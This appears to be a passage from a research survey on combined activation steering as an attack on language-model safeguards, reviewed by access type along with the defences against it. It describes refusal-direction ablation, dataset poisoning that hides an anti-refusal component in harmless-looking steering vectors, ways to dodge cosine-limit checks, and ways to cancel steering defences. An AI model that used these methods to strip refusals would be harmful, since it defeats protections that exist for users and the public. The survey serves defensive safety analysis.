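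## Who can use combined steering, and what defends against it

How much effort an auditor should spend on combinations of steering directions depends partly on who could apply them. A language model's attack surface, meaning the points at which someone can influence what it does, depends mostly on how its developer released it.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | Can this person steer along several directions? | What else can the same person do? |
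|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | Write jailbreak prompts, and fine-tune the model if the provider sells that service |
| Hosted service with adjustable features | Yes, within the provider's limits | Write jailbreak prompts |
| Supplying a steering vector or dataset to others | Yes, through whoever uses it | Publish altered models |
| Downloaded weights | Yes, without limits | Fine-tune the model, edit its weights, switch off filters and share the result |

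Someone who can only send text can't add steering vectors, but they may still benefit from ones the developer adds. For example, a vector for JSON output made models easier to attack with ordinary prompts.

*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a paid hosted service, Goodfire's Ember, that lets customers steer two Llama models along SAE features. The provider of such a service runs the model, so it can cap the steering strength, read the requests, filter the replies and withdraw a feature that causes trouble.

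Someone who runs a model with a shared steering vector may not know what the vector does, because someone else designed it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues point out that people already publish ready-made vectors on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and that a popular program for running models at home can load them.

People who download a model's weights have the most freedom to steer it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list steering among the forms of tampering that developers should test for, along with fine-tuning, pruning and direct editing of the weights. They also explain why mistakes in open models are hard to undo. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the previous version. It couldn't fix a flaw in gpt-oss-120b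 this way, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

### What combinations add for someone who has the weights

The main objection to worrying about combined steering is that people with a model's weights don't need it. They can fine-tune the model or download a copy that someone else has altered. If either works at least as well as combined steering, finding every dangerous combination would do little to prevent misuse.

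The evidence mostly supports this objection. *TamperBench* applied nine attacks to 21 open models and scored the answers with the StrongREJECT rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers tuned each attack separately for each model, and counted only settings that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Average scores for six kinds of harmful fine-tuning were between 0.76 and 0.84. The only attack that altered internal representations while the model ran was comparatively mild in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That attack did not steer along chosen directions, so the comparison is indirect.

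Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared fine-tuning with removing a single refusal direction in Llama 3 models of several sizes. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%. Neither method changed the models' scores much on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, so the safety training had mainly suppressed their tendency to answer.

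Removing a direction did preserve answer quality better than fine-tuning. On harmless trivia questions, a model judge typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', while it rated the answers of models without the refusal direction about as good as before. Removing a direction also needs no training. An attacker who wants good answers therefore has a reason to prefer it to fine-tuning, but no added reason to combine several directions, because removing one was enough in these models.

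Combining directions should help most in models that keep refusing after one direction is removed. Qwen3 8B is the clearest example so far, since it refused most harmful requests until the experimenter removed several directions. But fine-tuning brought the same model to a StrongREJECT score of 0.89 in *TamperBench*. The two experiments used different requests and scoring rules, so they don't show which method is stronger. Still, fine-tuning was a good alternative for an attacker who had failed with one direction.

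Larger models don't seem to escape. In smaller trials, the *TamperBench* researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B and reached scores of 0.88 and 0.93.

The objection could weaken if developers learn to make fine-tuning harder. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that defences built against fine-tuning can fail against attacks that don't use it, including the removal of a refusal direction. If a future model resisted both fine-tuning and the removal of any one direction, combined steering might become the easiest attack, but no such model seems to exist yet.

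### Altered copies

Many people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has altered. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed versions that are easier to run on ordinary computers, so deleting an original does little to make it unavailable. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions.

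Directional ablation has become a common way to make these models. An automated tool that appeared in late 2025 removes refusal directions with a single command, and by early 2026 it accounted for 54% of new original altered models. People published about 89 such models a month before the tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open models, notes that hobbyists have developed versions of the technique that remove several directions. Combined interventions may therefore already be in wide use, built into the weights of models that anyone can download and run without understanding the technique.

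The harm these models do is much harder to estimate. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that use or recommend them. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning built for purposes such as fraud or malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A language model sorted the Hugging Face models in one pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments.

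The earlier *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models, with an average of 15,461 downloads. That is about 179 million downloads in total, but 20 million of them belong to Mistral-7B-v0.1, an original base model rather than an altered copy. The figures suggest that unrestricted models are easy to find and popular, but they don't measure how many people used one to do something they couldn't otherwise have done.

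Some open models may comply with harmful requests without steering or any other alteration. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking and potentially harmful biology.

### How far open models are behind

The stakes depend on what open models can do, and the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The lag was 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model. These lags grow by a day every day until the next release, so Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

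The gap seems to be wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. The two organisations use different tests, so their estimates don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

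A model six months behind is still quite capable. In another experiment by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone who weakens the safeguards of a current open model gets a much more useful assistant than the small models used in most steering experiments.

### Why hosted services and shared vectors are different

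Combined steering could increase the risk of misuse more when attackers have fewer alternatives. Customers of a hosted service, for example, can't fine-tune the model or ablate a direction unless the provider offers it. If the provider has tested each feature separately and found it harmless, combining features might be the only way to get past refusal by steering. The provider would then be assuming that features that are harmless alone are also harmless together, which a single-feature audit doesn't show.

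This argument applies mainly to closed models. Ember's Llama models are open, so a customer who wanted to misuse one could download it instead. A company that offered feature steering for its best closed model would give customers a kind of access they couldn't get elsewhere.

But that company would have an easier job than an auditor who must consider every possible pair. It sees which features each customer has selected and can work out the total vector before applying it, so it can test just the combinations customers ask for and set one limit on the total strength. A filter on the replies would also help, because it works the same way however many features produced them, but anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

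A shared file that holds the sum of ten vectors looks the same as one that holds a single vector, so the user can't tell how many directions were combined. A user may also add vectors from different suppliers that each move the activation only slightly against refusal. If five vectors each move it by 0.2 units, the total is 1 unit, though none would look alarming alone. The user should therefore check the combined vector as well as each file.

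### A harmless-looking dataset with a harmful vector

Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed in June 2026 that someone who downloads a steering vector may not detect tampering even if they read the texts it came from and recompute the vector. They started with pairs of texts meant to produce harmless steering vectors, such as one that makes a model answer in Spanish or in lower case. They then made small wording changes, mostly swapping in words with similar meanings, so that the resulting vector also pointed partly against refusal.

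The experiments covered four traits in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. With the corrupted vectors, the models answered between 20% and 55% of harmful requests, which was 19 to 51 percentage points more than with the clean vectors. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote and counted incoherent ones as safe, so gibberish doesn't explain the increase. The corrupted vectors were about as long as the clean ones in seven of the eight cases, so stronger steering doesn't explain it either.

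None of the obvious checks would have caught the problem:

| Check by the user | Result |
|---|---|
| Recompute the vector from the texts | It matches, because the texts themselves are corrupted |
| Try the vector on harmless requests | The advertised trait appears about as often as before, or slightly more |
| Ask a language model to flag suspicious texts | It flags 17 of 960 corrupted texts (1.8%) |

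The language model in the last check was good at recognising openly harmful text. It flagged all 128 harmful requests in a control set and none of the harmless ones. The corrupted texts mostly got through because they contained nothing visibly harmful.

This attack targets the user, and the objection about fine-tuning is weaker here. A supplier could publish an altered model instead, but a user who is wary of unfamiliar models may still accept a small file described as changing only the formatting. But the corrupted vector combines a harmless trait with a push against one refusal direction, so the result doesn't depend on combining several harmful directions.

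### Removing the refusal component

The most direct defence is to remove a steering vector's component along the refusal direction before using the vector. The user does this once, to the vector and not to every activation, so the model's own use of that direction stays intact.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that this defense undid about 82% of the increase in attack success on average. An increase of 50 percentage points, for example, would shrink to 9. The model kept its advertised traits, and how often they appeared changed by at most 9 percentage points.

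These results are good partly because the defender removed the exact direction the attacker had targeted. The same step helped much less against the trait vectors of Li and colleagues, which nobody had designed to oppose refusal.

Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that users will reject any vector whose cosine similarity to the direction that weakens refusal is too high. In the case where the original attack had worked best, keeping the cosine below 0.10 left the attacker with 3% of the original gain. With a limit of 0.30, the attacker kept at most 9%.

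I would be cautious about using 0.30 as a general limit. In one of the other seven cases, the corrupted vectors had an average cosine of only 0.22, so a user with that limit would have accepted them, but they still raised the attack success rate by at least 19 points.

The larger gap is that both tests considered only one refusal direction. The attacker with a limited cosine still tried to align the vector with that direction and did not look for another. If refusal depended on five orthogonal directions, a supplied vector of length 1 could have a cosine of 0.25 with the harmful side of each. It would stay under a limit of 0.30 on every direction, but its component in the space of all five would have a length of √5 × 0.25, or about 0.56. Removing one direction from the vector would reduce this length only to 0.50.

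A user who knew all five directions could remove their whole span, but they would have to find the directions first, and removing each one may also weaken the intended trait. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* found that removing more directions mainly weakened the trait. Its vectors were not designed to evade the defence, though, so this result doesn't show whether the extra directions would be worth removing from a vector supplied by an attacker.

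### Defences that steer the model

Developers can also steer along several directions to defend a model against jailbreaks. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared how SAE features respond to the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak prompt around it, then adjusted the features that the jailbreak had changed most consistently. Good protection often required adjusting tens to hundreds of features.

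They tested this method on four models and thirteen kinds of jailbreak prompt. It gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than adding an ordinary difference vector, and it also worked on kinds of jailbreak that weren't used to choose the features. In three of the four models, a form of adversarial training achieved greater safety, but it reduced usefulness by a fixed amount that the developer couldn't adjust afterwards.

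Despite the number of features, the defence is a single vector. Assogba and colleagues show that for a fixed choice of features and strength, the whole adjustment is the same as adding one constant vector v to every activation. That makes it efficient to run. It also means that anyone who can steer at the same layer can cancel it exactly by adding −v:

(h + v) − v = h

This defence uses hundreds of features, but that doesn't necessarily protect against attacks that steer along hundreds of directions. It was designed for attackers who can only write prompts, and its experiments tested only prompts.

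*AdaSteer* varies the strength of the steering from one request to the next. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, use two vectors, one that increases refusal and one that encourages compliance with harmless requests:

h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

The strengths λ₁ and λ₂ depend on where the activation lies along two directions, one related to refusal and the other to harmfulness. A request that looks like a jailbreak gets a strong push towards refusal, and one that looks harmless gets a stronger push towards an answer. Because the steering varies with the request, the method doesn't reduce to a single constant vector.

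The table shows the average percentage of attacks that failed, over seven kinds of jailbreak prompt.

| Model | No defence | Best of six other defences | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.6 | 79.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4 | 69.6 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3 | 79.0 | 85.9 |

Zhao and colleagues report 38.1 for Llama without a defence, but their seven separate results average 44.6. Llama and Gemma more often answered harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, while Qwen answered them somewhat less often.

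These are large improvements against prompts, but Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who steers. Such an attacker could exploit the defence's dependence on the activation. If they shifted the activation of a harmful request until it looked harmless, the defence would push less towards refusal and more towards an answer. This matters only where a user can steer a model that the developer is also steering, as on a hosted service, because someone with the weights would leave the defence out.

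### Training against altered activations

A defence must be built into the weights to survive downloading. One such defence is latent adversarial training, in which the developer searches for changes to the model's activations that produce harmful behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite them. Of the defences here, it comes closest to dealing with combinations directly, because the search covers every sum of directions at a layer up to a chosen size, as an auditor's search for a harmful vector does.

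The training may not protect against all those changes, because the model trains only on the ones the search finds. Larger pushes may also still work, as may additions at layers the training didn't cover.

*TamperBench* included five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened. One was trained with latent adversarial training, and another, ReFAT, with training that simulates the removal of refusal. All five still scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under their worst attack. TAR, the version with the clearest improvement, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the general-knowledge test was only about 0.18 before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original.

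Those results show that it is not safe to release the hardened models on the assumption that nobody can alter them. They are weaker evidence about combined steering, because the strongest attacks were usually fine-tuning. A model could resist all steering up to a certain strength and still fail when someone changes its weights. None of the nine attacks steered along several chosen directions at once, so the models' resistance to combined steering remains untested.

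Developers might also try to make refusal depend on more directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on refusals with more varied openings can do this and make removing a single refusal vector less effective. An attacker could respond by removing several directions, which worked in Qwen3 8B. A developer who tested only the removal of one direction might therefore conclude that the model is protected when an attacker just has to do more work.

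*Fool's Gold* proposes a defence that changes the content of a model's answers after an attacker has removed its refusals. It draws on evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so in principle it shouldn't matter how many refusal directions the attacker removed. But an attacker who found the directions behind the new behaviour might remove those too.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

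Steering can make a model more likely to use information it learned in training, but is unlikely to supply detailed information it never learned. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, an attacker who overcomes the model's refusals gets a model that answers but lacks the dangerous information. Filtering the training data is the only defense discussed here that doesn't depend on identifying the right directions.

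*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after training. Casper and colleagues report that other defences have usually lasted at most several hundred steps when independent teams attacked them, even when their creators had reported resistance to thousands. Fine-tuning can add new knowledge and steering mostly can't, so filtering may also protect against combined steering, although these results don't test that directly.

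The approach has several limits, which Casper and colleagues describe:

- It works better for whole technical subjects, such as dangerous biology, than for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to obey harmful requests. A model can't avoid learning how to comply.
- It doesn't always work even for technical subjects. One attempt at filtering had little effect when researchers evaluated it on gpt-oss.
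- Some harmful knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. The skills needed to attack a computer system overlap with those needed to defend it.
- A model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it. Models with no training on biological threats answered questions about them when researchers supplied a textbook or a scientific paper containing the answer.

Steering is relevant to the last limit because an attacker could use it, along one direction or several, to remove the model's refusals, and then give the model access to a search engine. Unlearning methods applied after training offered some protection against supplied documents, but tampering removed that protection.

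Resisting 10,000 training steps also offers limited protection. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training data may be harder, but nobody knows how much that would slow a determined attacker.

### What developers and regulators ask for

Few developers report testing their open models against tampering, let alone against combined steering. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found that Meta and Alibaba had published some information about safety testing, but had apparently not removed the safeguards before testing. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for its models.

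Testing only the intact model is especially misleading for larger models. In the Llama 3 family, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology by its rate of compliance with dangerous requests. The product stayed below 0.05 for most of the intact models at every size, but it rose with model size when the safeguards were removed.

Government rules seem to address steering even less. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework so far does not cover open models. A search up to December 2026 found no government rule that requires developers to test combinations of directions.

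Websites that host models enforce their own rules unevenly. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models the paper identified. A few accounts produce many of the repackaged copies, so 10a Labs suggests that acting against those accounts would affect availability more than acting against the people who make the originals.

Casper and colleagues favour releasing models in stages. A developer might begin with text-only access, or keep part of the model on its own servers, and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. Hosted steering could be one of these stages, though Casper and colleagues don't propose it. The developer would see which combinations of features people try and how the model responds, while there was still time to change the model or withhold the weights.
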